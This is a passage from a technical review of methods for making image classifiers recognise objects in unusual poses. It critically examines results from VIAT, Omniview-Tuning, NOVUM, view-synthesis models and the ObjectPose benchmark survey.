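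Other rendered tests show smaller gains for ResNet-50. VIAT raised its accuracy from 28.15% to 38.96% on ImageNet-V, which uses an earlier collection of 100 objects. On ImageNet-V+, accuracy rose from 15.74% to 31.28%, even though that set shows the same 1,000 objects that Ruan and colleagues divided between training and testing. The ImageNet-V+ viewpoints came from a search for views that fool ViT-B/16, so ResNet-50 may have learned to handle mainly the viewpoints where it had failed itself. That can't explain the small gain on ImageNet-V, whose viewpoints came from a search for views that fool a ResNet-50. Some of what the network learned must be specific to the training objects or to the way Ruan and colleagues rendered them.

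Transformers did much better than convolutional networks on ImageNet-V+. VIAT raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 11.80% to 75.49% and of Swin-B from 24.00% to 79.25%, while the five convolutional networks ended between 27% and 36%. Ruan and colleagues report results on photographs only for ResNet-50, so those results don't show whether transformers would also do better there.

They also offer a mathematical guarantee, which they call ViewRS. It applies to a smoothed classifier, which averages the network's outputs over random shifts of the viewpoint with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the top class gets an average probability $p_A$ above one half, the prediction cannot change while the viewpoint moves by less than

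$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $p_A = 0.9$, for example, $r$ is about 0.13. VIAT raised ResNet-50's average radius from 0.105 to 0.150. A radius of 0.1 allows for a turn of up to 18 degrees in one of the three angles and less in the other two.

This guarantee is much narrower than the one an equivariant network gives for quarter turns. It covers only small movements around an object's usual viewpoint, and the smoothed classifier needs renderings of the object from many nearby viewpoints, which someone with only one photograph doesn't have.

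The test for the guarantee also shows a weakness in the 66% figure. Near the usual viewpoint, the smoothed ResNet-50 was certifiably correct on 41% of the test objects before VIAT and 77% after it. Certification is stricter than accuracy, but 41% is far below the 85.60% on photographs, so the network probably had trouble with these renderings even in ordinary poses before VIAT. A reference score from renderings in ordinary poses would therefore probably be lower than 85.60%, and part of VIAT's gain probably has little to do with pose.

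### Results on photographs

Ruan and colleagues then tested the same ResNet-50 on photographs from several other datasets, using only the classes that overlap with their 100. CO3D (about 18,600 objects), OOWL (about 500) and MIRO (about 120) show each object from several sides.

| Test set | Before | Random views | VIAT | Share closed by VIAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 35.92% | 36.02% | 37.39% | 3% |
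| OOWL | 51.41% | 51.24% | 52.13% | 2% |
| CO3D | 64.68% | 64.90% | 66.04% | 7% |
| MIRO | 57.41% | 58.78% | 65.86% | 30% |

On ObjectNet, training on random views raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and VIAT raises it by 1.5. With 85.60% again as the reference, VIAT closes about 66% of the gap on searched viewpoints and about 3% on ObjectNet.

These two percentages aren't strictly comparable. Searched viewpoints are close to the worst case, while ObjectNet's rotations are random. The reference also covers all 100 classes, and those that overlap with ObjectNet may be easier or harder than average. Most importantly, pose causes only part of the ObjectNet gap, so even fixing pose completely could not close it.

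A rough calculation shows that this last difference can't explain the whole discrepancy. If VIAT had fixed 66% of the errors that pose causes on ObjectNet, its gain of 1.47 points would mean that pose accounts for only 2.2 points of a 50-point gap. That is implausibly small, since Barbu and colleagues found differences of 15 to 20 points between the best and worst camera angles and rotations, even though their method exaggerates such differences. If pose accounts for a third of the gap, VIAT fixes about 9% of the errors it causes.

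Even the 1.47 points may have little to do with pose. VIAT also gained 1.29 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and 1.45 on ImageNet-R, which consists largely of drawings, sculptures and other depictions of objects. Pose isn't the main difficulty in either set, so these similar gains suggest a small general improvement. Longer training with renderings doesn't fully explain it, since random views slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A and left ImageNet-R unchanged.

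Both papers give a single figure for each of these conditions, with no repeated runs or error bars in the main text. Networks trained identically except for their random starting point can differ by a point or so on unfamiliar photographs. The ObjectNet gain is therefore too small to count as established, although the consistent direction across all the test sets makes pure chance less likely.

The larger gain on MIRO is the best evidence that rendered views can help with photographs. Of the four sets in the table, only MIRO and ObjectNet deliberately include views from all round the object, and MIRO does so without moving the object between rooms. Random renderings closed only 5% of MIRO's gap, so most of the gain came from the searched viewpoints rather than from more training on renderings. However, MIRO has only 12 classes, which may not all overlap with the training classes, so a few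 objects could account for much of the result.

Accuracy rose in all five classes tested on frames from Objectron, a collection of videos filmed around everyday objects. The gains averaged 2.3 points, ranging from 0.45 for shoes to 5.5 for cameras. Ruan and colleagues did not report scores for random views on these videos, so it is unclear how much of the gain required the search.

### Why so little reaches ObjectNet

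The network may have learned to treat renderings as a separate kind of picture. With one rendering for every 32 photographs, it could learn about the backs of rendered sofas without changing how it recognises photographed ones. This would explain why random renderings raised accuracy by 25 points on searched viewpoints but by almost nothing on ObjectNet. But MIRO's pictures are photographs too, and VIAT's gain on them was more than 8 points, so rendering style cannot be the whole explanation.

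The number of objects is another possible reason. VIAT trained on nine objects per class, too few to represent all sofas, for example, whereas a typical ImageNet class has about 1,300 training photographs. VIAT worked on the one synthetic object per class that Ruan and colleagues had held back, a much better result than Alcorn and colleagues got with one training object per class. Ibrahim and colleagues closed half of the pose gap on new rendered objects by varying roughly ten objects per class. Nine objects therefore seem to be enough for new objects of a similar kind. It is less clear that they are enough for the household objects in ObjectNet, because Barbu and colleagues avoided steering workers towards typical examples. Training VIAT with three, nine and thirty objects per class and comparing the ObjectNet scores would answer this.

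VIAT also left out some poses that ObjectNet includes. Ruan and colleagues fitted their neural models to pictures taken from the upper hemisphere, which show little of an object's underside, and they limited one of the camera's three angles to 30 degrees in either direction. ObjectNet's instructions spread the rotations over the whole sphere, so its photographs include chairs on their backs and upside-down teapots. The experiments on restricted viewpoints give little reason to expect a network to handle such views without training on them.

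The remaining explanation is that ObjectNet is hard mainly for other reasons, such as backgrounds and unusual examples of each class. For comparison, in their one fine-tuning test, Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-152 on some ObjectNet photographs and tested it on others from the same classes.

| ObjectNet photographs per class | Accuracy, 113 classes shared with ImageNet |
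|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| 8 | 39% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 64 | 50% |

Training on eight ObjectNet photographs of each class, about 900 in all, raised accuracy by 10 points. VIAT gained a point and a half with renderings of 900 objects. The networks and classes differ, but the gap is large, and the photographs would probably have helped more if training had not been limited to the last layer.

The comparison doesn't show that the photographs taught the network about pose, because they came from the same project as the test photographs, with the same kinds of rooms and phone cameras, and could have taught it about backgrounds and lighting instead. Even with that similarity, 64 photographs per class closed only about half of a gap of 40 to 45 points. Barbu and colleagues point out that eight images per class raised accuracy by about 37 points on average across 11 other datasets. They take the smaller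 gain as evidence that the difficulty lies in the varied rotations, viewpoints and backgrounds rather than in a superficial peculiarity of the pictures. That reading is reasonable, but a last layer can only recombine features from earlier layers, which had learned from ImageNet alone.

Ruan and colleagues report only VIAT's overall score on ObjectNet, but breaking that score down by rotation could narrow down the cause of the gain without any new training. Every ObjectNet photograph has a label for its room, rotation and camera angle. If the gain were concentrated in unusual rotations, it would come from better handling of pose, whereas an even gain across all rotations would point to something more general.

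### Generating new views from one picture

VIAT needs many pictures of each object, which ImageNet doesn't have. A generative model might produce the missing views from a single photograph.

Ge, Zhao and Itti (2020), in *Pose Augmentation*, built such a model, called OPT-Net, and trained it on photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable. Its generator turns a picture into a description from which a second network can't predict the pose, then combines this description with a target pose to generate a new picture of the vehicle. A discriminator is trained to distinguish real pictures from generated ones and to classify the pose, and its feedback trains the generator to produce realistic pictures with the right pose. The model must also be able to turn the new picture back into the original, which makes it less likely to change the vehicle's identity.

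Ge and colleagues tested OPT-Net with ten classes of vehicle. Five classes, including cars and boats, appeared in all six poses in training, and the other five, including buses and trains, appeared in only two. OPT-Net generated the four missing poses for the restricted classes. Ge and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on the enlarged set and tested it on photographs of new vehicles in all six poses. The first column of scores below is the overall accuracy they report, and the second is the average over the five restricted classes, weighted equally.

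| Training pictures | All ten classes | Five restricted classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 52.3% | 42.6% |
| With ordinary augmentation, such as cropping | 52.3% | 44.5% |
| With generated views of the missing poses | 59.2% | 53.5% |
| With real photographs of the missing poses | 59.2% | 57.2% |

Generated views helped as much as real ones over all ten classes. On the five restricted classes, which are a better test, they provided about three quarters of the benefit of real photographs. This shortfall does not show up in the overall accuracy because the network trained on real photographs did worse on the other five classes.

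Synthesised views may help with one of the main obstacles to multiview training, which is that classifiers shown only some classes from many sides transfer little of that knowledge to other classes. OPT-Net was trained on buses in only two poses, but it learned from cars and boats how a vehicle's appearance changes as it turns, and used this to generate images of buses in the other four poses. Adding intermediate poses that no camera had recorded raised overall accuracy to 61.2%, though this set also had 76% more pictures.

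The gains were smaller in a harder case. Ge and colleagues chose six household objects that a classifier easily confuses, such as combs and toothbrushes, and trained it on real photographs showing only one pose of each. Adding generated views raised accuracy from 75.1% to 83.2%, but real photographs of all the poses gave 99.8%. On ImageNet photographs, they found the generated views "not as good" and suggested adapting the model to such pictures. They didn't test whether adding these views to ImageNet makes a classifier more tolerant of pose.

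Newer generators can handle much more varied scenes. In robotics, *View-Invariant Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Novel View Synthesis* (2024) describes VISTA, a method that redraws a robot's training pictures from new camera positions so that the robot can still work when its camera moves. The experiments use views from a simulator as an upper bound on what generated views can achieve. A test for image classifiers could use the same design by training one network on generated views and another on true renderings of the same objects.

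*InfiNoVA* (2026) points out that VISTA can produce only a limited range of views because its generator has to invent the parts of the scene that the original picture doesn't show. *InfiNoVA* instead reconstructs the scene in 3D from several real cameras, then renders new views. This leaves less to invent but again requires multiview data.

Surfaces invented by a generator may matter less for classification than for robots. A mug with the wrong pattern on its back is still a valid training example, although a handle added to the hidden side of a tumbler would make the label wrong. The greater risk is probably that a generator trained mostly on ordinary photographs will produce poor images of objects in unusual poses, which are the poses the classifier most needs.

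Filtering out bad views automatically is also difficult. *Appreciate the View* (2025) tests whether common measures can tell a valid new view of an object from an invalid one. A standard similarity score based on CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, was higher on average for the invalid views (0.96) than for the valid ones (0.89). A program that keeps only the views CLIP scores as most similar to the original could discard good views and keep bad ones. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's features and the angle of the turn did better, ranking a valid view above an invalid one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With features from an image-generating diffusion model, the figure was 90%.

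Generators can also produce whole objects, which would help if VIAT's main limitation is having only nine objects per class. *Text-guided Synthetic Geometric Augmentation for Zero-shot 3D Understanding* (2025) doubles a training set of 3D objects by adding objects generated from text descriptions, which raised accuracy by 3.0 to 8.7 points on three tests of 3D object recognition. Those tests use 3D data rather than photographs, so a classifier trained on renderings of the generated objects would still have to overcome the difference between renderings and photographs.

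## Fine-tuning on many views of an object and building 3D structure into the model

VIAT had only nine training objects per class, all synthetic, and its search needed a separate renderer for each one. Some of the same researchers addressed both limits in *Omniview-Tuning*. They collected 4.6 million captioned pictures of about 95,000 objects, and roughly half of the pictures are frames from videos of real things. Their method (OVT) picks bad viewpoints from these pictures, which takes much less computation than searching for them with a renderer. They also switched from ordinary classifiers to CLIP and similar models.

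CLIP has two networks. One turns a picture into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and the other does the same for text. Training moves each picture's embedding towards its own caption's embedding and away from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, a program embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a bus" for each class and picks the class whose phrase has the embedding closest to the photograph's. A pose failure occurs when, for example, tipping the bus over moves the photograph's embedding closer to the phrase for another class.

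### How Omniview-Tuning works

The real objects come from *MVImgNet* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of videos of everyday objects filmed from many sides. The project page for *Omniview-Tuning* lists about 78,000 of these, plus about 21,000 synthetic objects from Objaverse and the 1,000 from VIAT, which adds up to slightly more than the total in the paper. The team rendered each synthetic object from 100 random viewpoints in the upper hemisphere. A captioning model wrote the descriptions, but it had pose failures of its own and called the same couch a couch from one side and a bed from another, so the team included the true category in each caption request.

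Let $z_{ij}$ be the embedding of view $j$ of object $i$, and $c_i$ the object's average embedding. OVT minimises

$$L_{\text{text}}+\lambda\sum_i\;\max_{|O_i|=K}\;\sum_{j\in O_i}\max\big(d(z_{ij},c_i)+m,\;0\big).$$

$L_{\text{text}}$ is CLIP's usual loss for matching pictures to captions, $d$ is the cosine distance between two embeddings, and $m$ is a constant margin. The maximum over $O_i$ selects the $K$ views of each object that are furthest from the average. With $K = 5$, training pulls these five views towards the average, and only the caption loss acts on the others. An encoder that gave every picture the same embedding would minimise the second term, but $L_{\text{text}}$ would penalise it because it could not match pictures to captions.

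The average is a weighted one:

$$c_i=\sum_j w_{ij}z_{ij},\qquad w_{ij}\propto\frac{1}{\sum_{h\in Q_{ij}}d(z_{ij},z_{ih})},$$

where $Q_{ij}$ contains the five views most similar to view $j$. Suppose the five distances add up to 0.5 for a side view of a bus, which resembles many other views, and to 2 for a steep view of its roof. The side view then counts four times as much, so the centre stays among the typical views and the roof view has to move.

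OVT also trains only a small part of the model, 6.6 million of 151 million parameters in the smallest version. It leaves the text network unchanged. In the picture network's attention layers, each weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, and training adjusts only $B$ and $A$. $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, so a $W$ with 768 rows and columns requires 12,288 adjustable numbers instead of 589,824. A small extra module called VIFormer then transforms the finished embedding, and the model uses a mixture of 10% transformed and 90% original embedding.

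All this means training takes fairly little computing time. The team reports that VIAT takes around 400 hours on one graphics processor for a ResNet-50 and 1,000 objects. OVT takes about 12 hours per pass through the data for the smaller CLIP models. The smallest OpenCLIP model trained for 35,000 steps of 512 pictures, which is about three passes, or 36 hours.

### Gains on viewpoint tests and losses elsewhere

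The training mix included the ImageNet training photographs as well as the multiview pictures. The table shows accuracy before and after OVT for two sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and for the largest MetaCLIP, the strongest model the team started from. OOD-CV contains real photographs in ten classes, sorted by what is unusual about them, and the table's OOD-CV row covers unusual poses. CIFAR-100 consists of tiny photographs in 100 classes.

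| Test set | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V+ | 37.1 → 59.5% | 53.2 → 69.8% | 66.4 → 75.4% |
| ImageNet-V | 54.4 → 61.9% | 65.7 → 72.2% | 77.3 → 79.3% |
| OOD-CV, pose | 46.9 → 52.8% | 52.4 → 57.3% | 58.9 → 57.0% |
| MIRO | 33.0 → 35.4% | 42.3 → 50.0% | 48.1 → 46.4% |
| ImageNet | 66.5 → 67.8% | 75.2 → 77.3% | 79.1 → 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.8 → 65.0% | 83.7 → 79.2% | 84.1 → 84.0% |
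| ImageNet-Sketch | 53.6 → 45.8% | 63.2 → 61.9% | 68.9 → 64.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.0 → 50.3% | 74.5 → 71.3% | 81.8 → 77.0% |

OVT raises the smaller OpenCLIP model's accuracy by 22.4 points on the synthetic objects of ImageNet-V+ but by only 2.4 points on the photographs in MIRO. The model's accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet was 81.1%. Relative to that score, OVT closes about half of the gap on ImageNet-V+ and 5% of the gap on MIRO. This reference is rough because the subset doesn't show the same objects in ordinary poses, but a better one would hardly change the contrast between the two datasets.

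*Omniview-Tuning* claims to maintain performance on other images "without significant performance trade-offs". But in its results table, the smaller OpenCLIP model loses 10.8 points on CIFAR-100, 7.8 on sketches and 10.7 on ImageNet-R's drawings and sculptures. The claim is based on averages. Across the five test sets that involve changes other than viewpoint, the model's average falls by only 2.5 points, because an 8-point gain on one of them, ImageNet-O, offsets some of the losses. Without ImageNet-O, the average falls by 5.1 points.

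The pattern of losses suggests that fine-tuning makes the models less accurate on kinds of pictures that are rare or absent in the training mix. Accuracy held up on ImageNet and on ImageNet-V2, a set of similar photographs. The mix contained many such photographs but few sketches, if any. BLIP, another captioning-based model that the team fine-tuned, gained 8.8 points on ImageNet but lost 4.5 on sketches. Training only small added matrices limits how many parameters can change, but the changes still affect the embedding of every picture, including pictures unlike any in the training mix.

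The larger OpenCLIP model loses less accuracy, at 4.5 points on CIFAR-100, 1.3 on sketches and 3.2 on ImageNet-R, and gains more on MIRO, at 7.7 points. Its size may not be the reason for the smaller losses, though, because it trained for only 20,000 steps of 256 pictures. It therefore processed less than a third as many pictures as the smaller model and had less opportunity to forget. Training both on the same number of pictures would show how much of the difference comes from size.

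OVT helps the strongest starting model, the large MetaCLIP, only with synthetic objects. The model gains 9 points on ImageNet-V+ but loses 1.9 on OOD-CV's unusual poses and 1.7 on MIRO. Drops this small could be chance, but they are still a poor sign for OVT, because a model that already recognises odd views fairly well gains nothing from it on photographs of such views.

The seven models that the team fine-tuned gained an average of 16.1 points on ImageNet-V+, 4.9 on OOD-CV's unusual poses and 3.2 on MIRO. The 4.9-point gain is the best evidence that OVT helps with photographs. The same models gained an average of only 0.2 points on the team's general OOD-CV test, so the gain on unusual poses isn't just a general improvement on OOD-CV images. The gain on unusual poses is also larger than VIAT's 1.5-point gain on ObjectNet, although the two tests differ too much for a close comparison.

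The gain on photographs mostly disappeared when the team put OVT's fine-tuned CLIP encoder into larger models that describe pictures in words, two sizes of LLaVA and two of OpenFlamingo. The share of outputs containing the correct category rose by 4.5 to 6 points on ImageNet-V+, but changed by between −0.4 and +1.1 points on OOD-CV's photographs of unusual poses. The language model attached to the encoder may already make up for some of the encoder's errors, or it may need retraining to use the improvement.

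### Whether the models had already seen the test objects

The gain on ImageNet-V+ might be larger than the others because the models were trained on the same objects they were tested on. ImageNet-V+ probably shows the 1,000 VIAT objects, since Ruan and colleagues describe both collections in the same terms, and the OVT team's captioning tests use the VIAT objects as the ordinary-view counterpart to ImageNet-V+.

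VIAT kept one object in ten out of training, but the project page for *Omniview-Tuning* lists all 1,000 objects, with 100,000 renderings, as part of the training set and mentions no held-out objects. Most probably, then, every object in ImageNet-V+ was also a training object, and the test would cover only new viewpoints of familiar objects.

ImageNet-V gives some idea of the difference this overlap makes, since its 100 objects come from an earlier collection. Again using accuracy on the 100-class subset as the reference, OVT closes 28% of the gap on ImageNet-V for the smaller OpenCLIP model, compared with 51% on ImageNet-V+. For the larger OpenCLIP model, the figures are 31% and 49%. Ruan and colleagues and Dong and colleagues also searched for the two sets' viewpoints in different ways, so overlap needn't explain the whole difference. The VIAT objects make up only about 2% of the multiview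 pictures, which limits how well a model could memorise them. Repeating the training without those 1,000 objects would settle the question with little effort.

### Separating alignment from ordinary fine-tuning

Some of the gain might come simply from more training on labelled pictures, including ImageNet's. *Omniview-Tuning* tested this on the larger OpenCLIP model by adding the parts of its method one at a time, and reported averages over three groups of test sets.

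| Training | Ordinary images | Changes other than viewpoint | Viewpoint tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 81.9% | 56.8% | 53.4% |
| Caption loss only | 79.4% | 56.2% | 56.0% |
| Caption loss and VIFormer | 79.9% | 55.4% | 57.5% |
| Full method, with alignment | 81.8% | 57.3% | 62.3% |

Of the 8.9 points gained on viewpoint tests, 2.6 come from fine-tuning with the caption loss alone, 1.5 from the extra module, and 4.8 from alignment, which pulls deviant views towards the centre. ImageNet photographs can't explain the gain from alignment, since the versions with and without it were trained on the same pictures. The ImageNet photographs and the multiview pictures could each explain some of the 2.6 points from fine-tuning. Separating their effects would require a model fine-tuned on ImageNet alone, which the team didn't train.

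Alignment also raised the other two averages by 1.9 points each. If that reflects a general improvement, only about 3 of the 4.8 points are specific to viewpoint. ImageNet-V+ also makes up a quarter of the average for viewpoint tests but contributes almost half of the full method's gain. The ablation has no separate scores for MIRO or OOD-CV, so it doesn't show how much alignment helps with photographs.

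Choosing the worst views mattered much less for OVT than for VIAT. With the smaller OpenCLIP model, the full method averaged 52.6% on viewpoint tests. Picking views at random for alignment gave 51.5%, and picking both the views and the centre at random gave 51.9%. The main results list 52.4% for what seems to be the same full method, so some of a one-point difference could be chance. In VIAT, searched viewpoints beat random ones by 26 points for ResNet-50. The gain was larger there partly because VIAT's test used viewpoints from the same kind of search as its training. OVT can also choose only from the 30 to 100 pictures available for each object, which may not include any really bad view.

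### Storing a 3D model of each class

Unlike OVT, a neural mesh model represents the shape of an object. *Unified Category-Level Object Detection and Pose Estimation from RGB Images* (2025) gives each category a box-shaped mesh with the category's average proportions, and attaches a learned list of numbers, called a feature vector, to each point of the mesh. The box for buses has one vector for the area around a front wheel and another for the rear window. A network extracts similar vectors from a photograph, and matching the two sets shows where the object is and how it is turned. The paper uses the model to find objects and estimate their poses, but does not address classification.

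A simple way to turn such a model into a classifier is to fit every class's mesh to the photograph and choose the class that fits best. *NOVUM* (Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tried this with NeMo, an earlier neural mesh model. It got 43.2% of OOD-CV's unusual poses right, compared with 61.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. NeMo's training separates the vectors for different parts of a bus, but it doesn't separate a bus's vectors from a train's.

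Jesslen and colleagues built their own classifier, NOVUM, to fix this. Each class has a box with about 1,100 points on its surface, and each point $k$ has a vector $C_k$. Every training photograph comes with a label for the object's class and another for its pose. The pose label lets the program calculate where each visible point of the box falls in the photograph. If $f$ is the network's vector at that place, training reduces

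$$-\log\frac{e^{f\cdot C_k}}{e^{f\cdot C_k}+\sum_{C\in N}e^{f\cdot C}},$$

where $N$ contains vectors from distant points on the same box, from other classes and from backgrounds (Jesslen and colleagues weight these groups differently). The loss is small when $f$ matches its own point and nothing else. Photographs of different buses from different directions all contribute to one vector for the front wheel, so the network learns to describe a front wheel in much the same way from every side. This is a kind of multiview training that doesn't need several views of the same bus.

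To classify a new photograph, the program compares the vector $f_i$ at each place $i$ with every point vector of class $y$ and every background vector $\beta_n$, keeps the best match, and adds up the results:

$$S_y=\sum_i\max\Big\{\max_{k}f_i\cdot C_k,\;\max_n f_i\cdot\beta_n\Big\}.$$

Suppose a photograph has three places, showing a wheel, a window and the road. For the class "bus", the best matches are 0.9 for the wheel, 0.8 for the window and 0.7 for the road, which matches a background vector. These add up to a score of 2.4. For "chair", the wheel and the window reach only 0.3 and 0.4, and the road again adds 0.7. That class scores 1.4, so the predicted class is "bus".

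The positions of the points on the box don't appear in this formula. NOVUM uses 3D geometry to organise its training but not to classify, so it would give a bus with its wheels on the roof the same score as a normal bus. Leaving out geometry makes classification about as fast as with an ordinary network. It could also help with odd poses, because an overturned bus still has its wheels and windows, and any recognisable part adds to the score. But NOVUM lacks the guarantee of an equivariant network, because its vectors come from a ResNet-50 with a few extra layers, which may describe an upside-down wheel quite differently from an upright one.

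### What the 3D structure contributes

On OOD-CV's unusual poses, NOVUM scored 88.1%. The table sets this beside the other kinds of change in the same test.

| Classifier | Context | Pose | Shape | Texture | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.1% | 61.2% | 55.2% | 48.3% | 47.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 57.8% | 67.3% | 61.0% | 54.7% | 54.5% |
| Swin-T | 63.0% | 71.4% | 65.9% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
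| NeMo, as a classifier | 52.2% | 43.2% | 54.8% | 45.5% | 40.4% |
| NOVUM | 85.3% | 88.1% | 83.6% | 90.1% | 82.8% |
| Share of ResNet-50's errors removed by NOVUM | 73% | 69% | 63% | 81% | 67% |

NOVUM removes 69% of ResNet-50's errors on unusual poses, but it removes a similar share of the errors caused by every other kind of change, including weather. If its 3D structure worked by making the classifier tolerant of rotation, it should reduce pose errors more than the others. A more general cause seems more likely, such as collecting evidence from many separate parts and comparing it with explicit models of the background.

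NOVUM can also estimate an object's pose, by rotating the box until its vectors fit the photograph. On the photographs with unusual poses, Jesslen and colleagues found that the estimate was within 30 degrees of the true pose only 24.8% of the time, the lowest rate among the six models they compared (ResNet-50 reached 50.5%). So NOVUM usually classifies these objects correctly but estimates their pose poorly.

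Jesslen and colleagues also replaced the 1,100 vectors of each class with a single one. Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 93.2% on ordinary photographs and from 59.2% to 44.0% on heavily covered objects. Replacing the box with a sphere made almost no difference, so the number of vectors matters much more than the shape that holds them. They ran this comparison only on ordinary and partly covered objects, so it doesn't show how much the vectors help with unusual poses. A more informative control would keep 1,100 vectors per class but learn them without pose labels.

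The ordinary networks in the table may also be weaker than they need to be. Jesslen and colleagues trained each of them to output both class and pose, to give them the same 3D information as NOVUM. Madan and colleagues found that training one network to output both made it much worse at recognising objects from unfamiliar viewpoints. Classifiers without the pose output would have been a useful second baseline.

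Newer results add to this doubt. In *Escaping Plato's Cave*, Pham, Schiele and colleagues (2025) simplified NOVUM into a classifier called CAVE, which groups each class's vectors into a few recognisable parts, such as wheels. CAVE averaged 81.4% on OOD-CV. A label-free concept bottleneck model, which has no 3D structure and classifies by features that a language model lists for each class, averaged 83.6%. Several other methods without 3D structure scored between 73% and 76%, whereas ResNet-50 averaged 51.4% in the NOVUM comparison. Differences in training or in the version of the test could explain some of that gap, but a classifier without 3D structure can evidently come close to NOVUM's average of 85.2%. Pham and colleagues report results only for the five kinds of change together, with no separate figure for unusual poses.

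CAVE had a much clearer advantage when something covered part of the object. With 40 to 60% of the object hidden, it scored 86.6% and the concept bottleneck model 68.7%. This could matter for turns in depth if ordinary networks fail on them because the object hides parts of itself, as Cooper and colleagues suspected. But a turn also changes how the visible parts look, which a pasted-on patch does not.

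The need for pose labels limits both classifiers. ImageNet has none, and these experiments cover only 10 to 12 classes, most of them vehicles and furniture. Pham and colleagues suggest that existing pose estimators could supply the labels. Those estimators would probably make most of their mistakes on unusual poses, where the labels matter most.

### General image features

Most image encoders now serve many tasks besides classification, so some researchers use multiview data to improve the encoder itself. In 3D-aware fine-tuning, they use several pictures of a scene to adjust a trained encoder so that its features for the same physical point agree across pictures. Pham and colleagues cite work in which 3D information improved features for segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which object) and for estimating depth. Better depth estimates don't imply better recognition, though, because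 a network can correctly estimate the distance to each part of an overturned chair and still classify it as a table.

Self-supervised training needs no labels. The DINO family of encoders learns by giving similar features to several altered copies of one picture, such as different crops, but these copies never show a new side of the object. Multiview self-supervised training instead uses pictures from different viewpoints, so the network has to find what the front and back of a bus have in common. The alignment term in OVT does much the same with captions added. The 4.8-point difference in OVT's ablation is the closest these studies come to measuring how much multiview alignment helps recognition.

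In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) tested how stable the features of seven encoders are when the camera moves. None of the encoders was trained specifically to handle changes in viewpoint. The researchers grouped video frames of 15 kinds of object by camera angle. They stored the features of small patches from some angles with the correct labels, then labelled each patch from other angles using the 30 most similar stored patches. They scored the results by the overlap between predicted and true regions.

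DINOv3, the best of the seven encoders, scored 0.81 when the stored frames were taken every 30 degrees from 0 to 90, and 0.77 when they came from a single angle. CLIP fell from 0.76 to 0.70, and TIPS had the largest drop, from 0.67 to 0.46. Lilova and colleagues suggest that learning from altered copies makes DINO's features steadier, but the encoders also differ in training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

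These scores mainly measure how well an encoder matches points. The stored frames and the test frames seem to show the same individual objects, so a patch can get its label by resembling a stored patch of the same spot on the same sofa, seen from a slightly different angle. The camera also moves around objects in their ordinary positions, so an encoder could score well and still fail on a sofa standing on its end.

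### Searching for the object behind the picture

A model could also infer the object's 3D shape and the camera's position together by searching for a combination that reproduces the image. *Infer3D* (Kiruga, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) does this to reconstruct objects in 3D from a single image.

Their method uses an image generator $G$ that produces only familiar views, and a network $\Phi$ that turns a familiar view into a 3D object. Given a picture $I$ from an odd viewpoint, the program looks for a generator setting $z$ and a camera position $\theta$ that minimise

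$$L\big(R(\Phi(G(z)),\theta),\,I\big)+\lambda\,\lVert z-\bar z\rVert^2,$$

where $R$ renders the object from the chosen camera position, $L$ measures how far the rendering is from the picture, and the last term keeps $z$ close to $\bar z$, the average of the settings from which the search began. The search starts from many random camera positions and drops the worst candidates as it goes. The odd picture never enters $\Phi$, which receives only views of the kind it was trained on. To save time, the program can run the search only when a quick first attempt reproduces the picture badly.

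Kiruga and colleagues report that their method reconstructs objects from unfamiliar viewpoints better than networks that go straight from picture to shape, including networks with as much training data or more. They don't test recognition. Still, the search amounts to canonicalisation for rotations in depth, since $G(z)$ shows the pictured object from a familiar viewpoint, and an ordinary classifier could label that view.

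Such a classifier would depend on how the generator fills in hidden surfaces, so it could still mistake a mug for a tumbler when the handle is out of view. The generator would also have to cover every class the classifier might be shown, because a search limited to cars and chairs could match a teapot only to an oddly shaped car or chair.

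## Comparisons of pretrained models and of people on unusual poses

Few laboratories can afford to train a very large network several times just to change one setting. It is cheaper to download pretrained networks and test them all on the same poses. These surveys cover much larger models than the controlled experiments do, so they show how well the best models recognize objects in unusual poses. They are weaker evidence about causes, because networks from different laboratories differ in training data, size, architecture, augmentation and input resolution all at once.

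### ObjectPose

Abbas and Deny's 2022 survey covers networks that are now several generations old, but its test set, ObjectPose, isolates pose unusually well. They started with about 30 3D models and kept 17, each from a different ImageNet class, that ResNet-50 labelled correctly in more than 90% of upright views. They rotated each object about three axes in two-degree steps, leaving out rotations that give ordinary views, such as turning a truck on the road. They showed each object against two photographic backgrounds and a plain grey one, which made 27,540 images in total. The 1,683 images within 10 degrees of upright provide the reference score.

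All 38 networks did worse on the unusual poses, with drops of 14.5 to 45.5 points and an average of 29.5. Networks trained on ImageNet alone did worst as a group, those pretrained on the 14 million pictures of ImageNet-21k did better, and the best had trained on at least 300 million pictures. CLIP was an exception, because it had trained on 400 million captioned pictures but did poorly, perhaps because nobody had fine-tuned it on ImageNet's classes. Adding words such as "flipped" or "upside-down" to its class phrases helped only slightly, and CLIP then did worse on upright objects than it had with the general phrases.

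This ranking does not separate the effect of training data from that of network size. Five networks were pretrained on at least 300 million images before fine-tuning on ImageNet, and four of these have more than 300 million parameters. Most of the networks trained only on ImageNet have fewer than 100 million. The five also take larger images than the standard 224 by 224 pixels.

EfficientNet-L2 and EfficientNet-B7 come closer to a controlled comparison, because both are convolutional networks trained by the same method, Noisy Student, on the same 300 million automatically labelled photographs plus ImageNet. L2, with 480 million parameters, had the smallest drop of all 38 networks. B7, with 66 million, only matched many networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, although its ImageNet accuracy was 1.5 points below L2's. More data therefore seems to help with pose mainly when the network is large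 enough to use it.

### Noisy Student and SWAG

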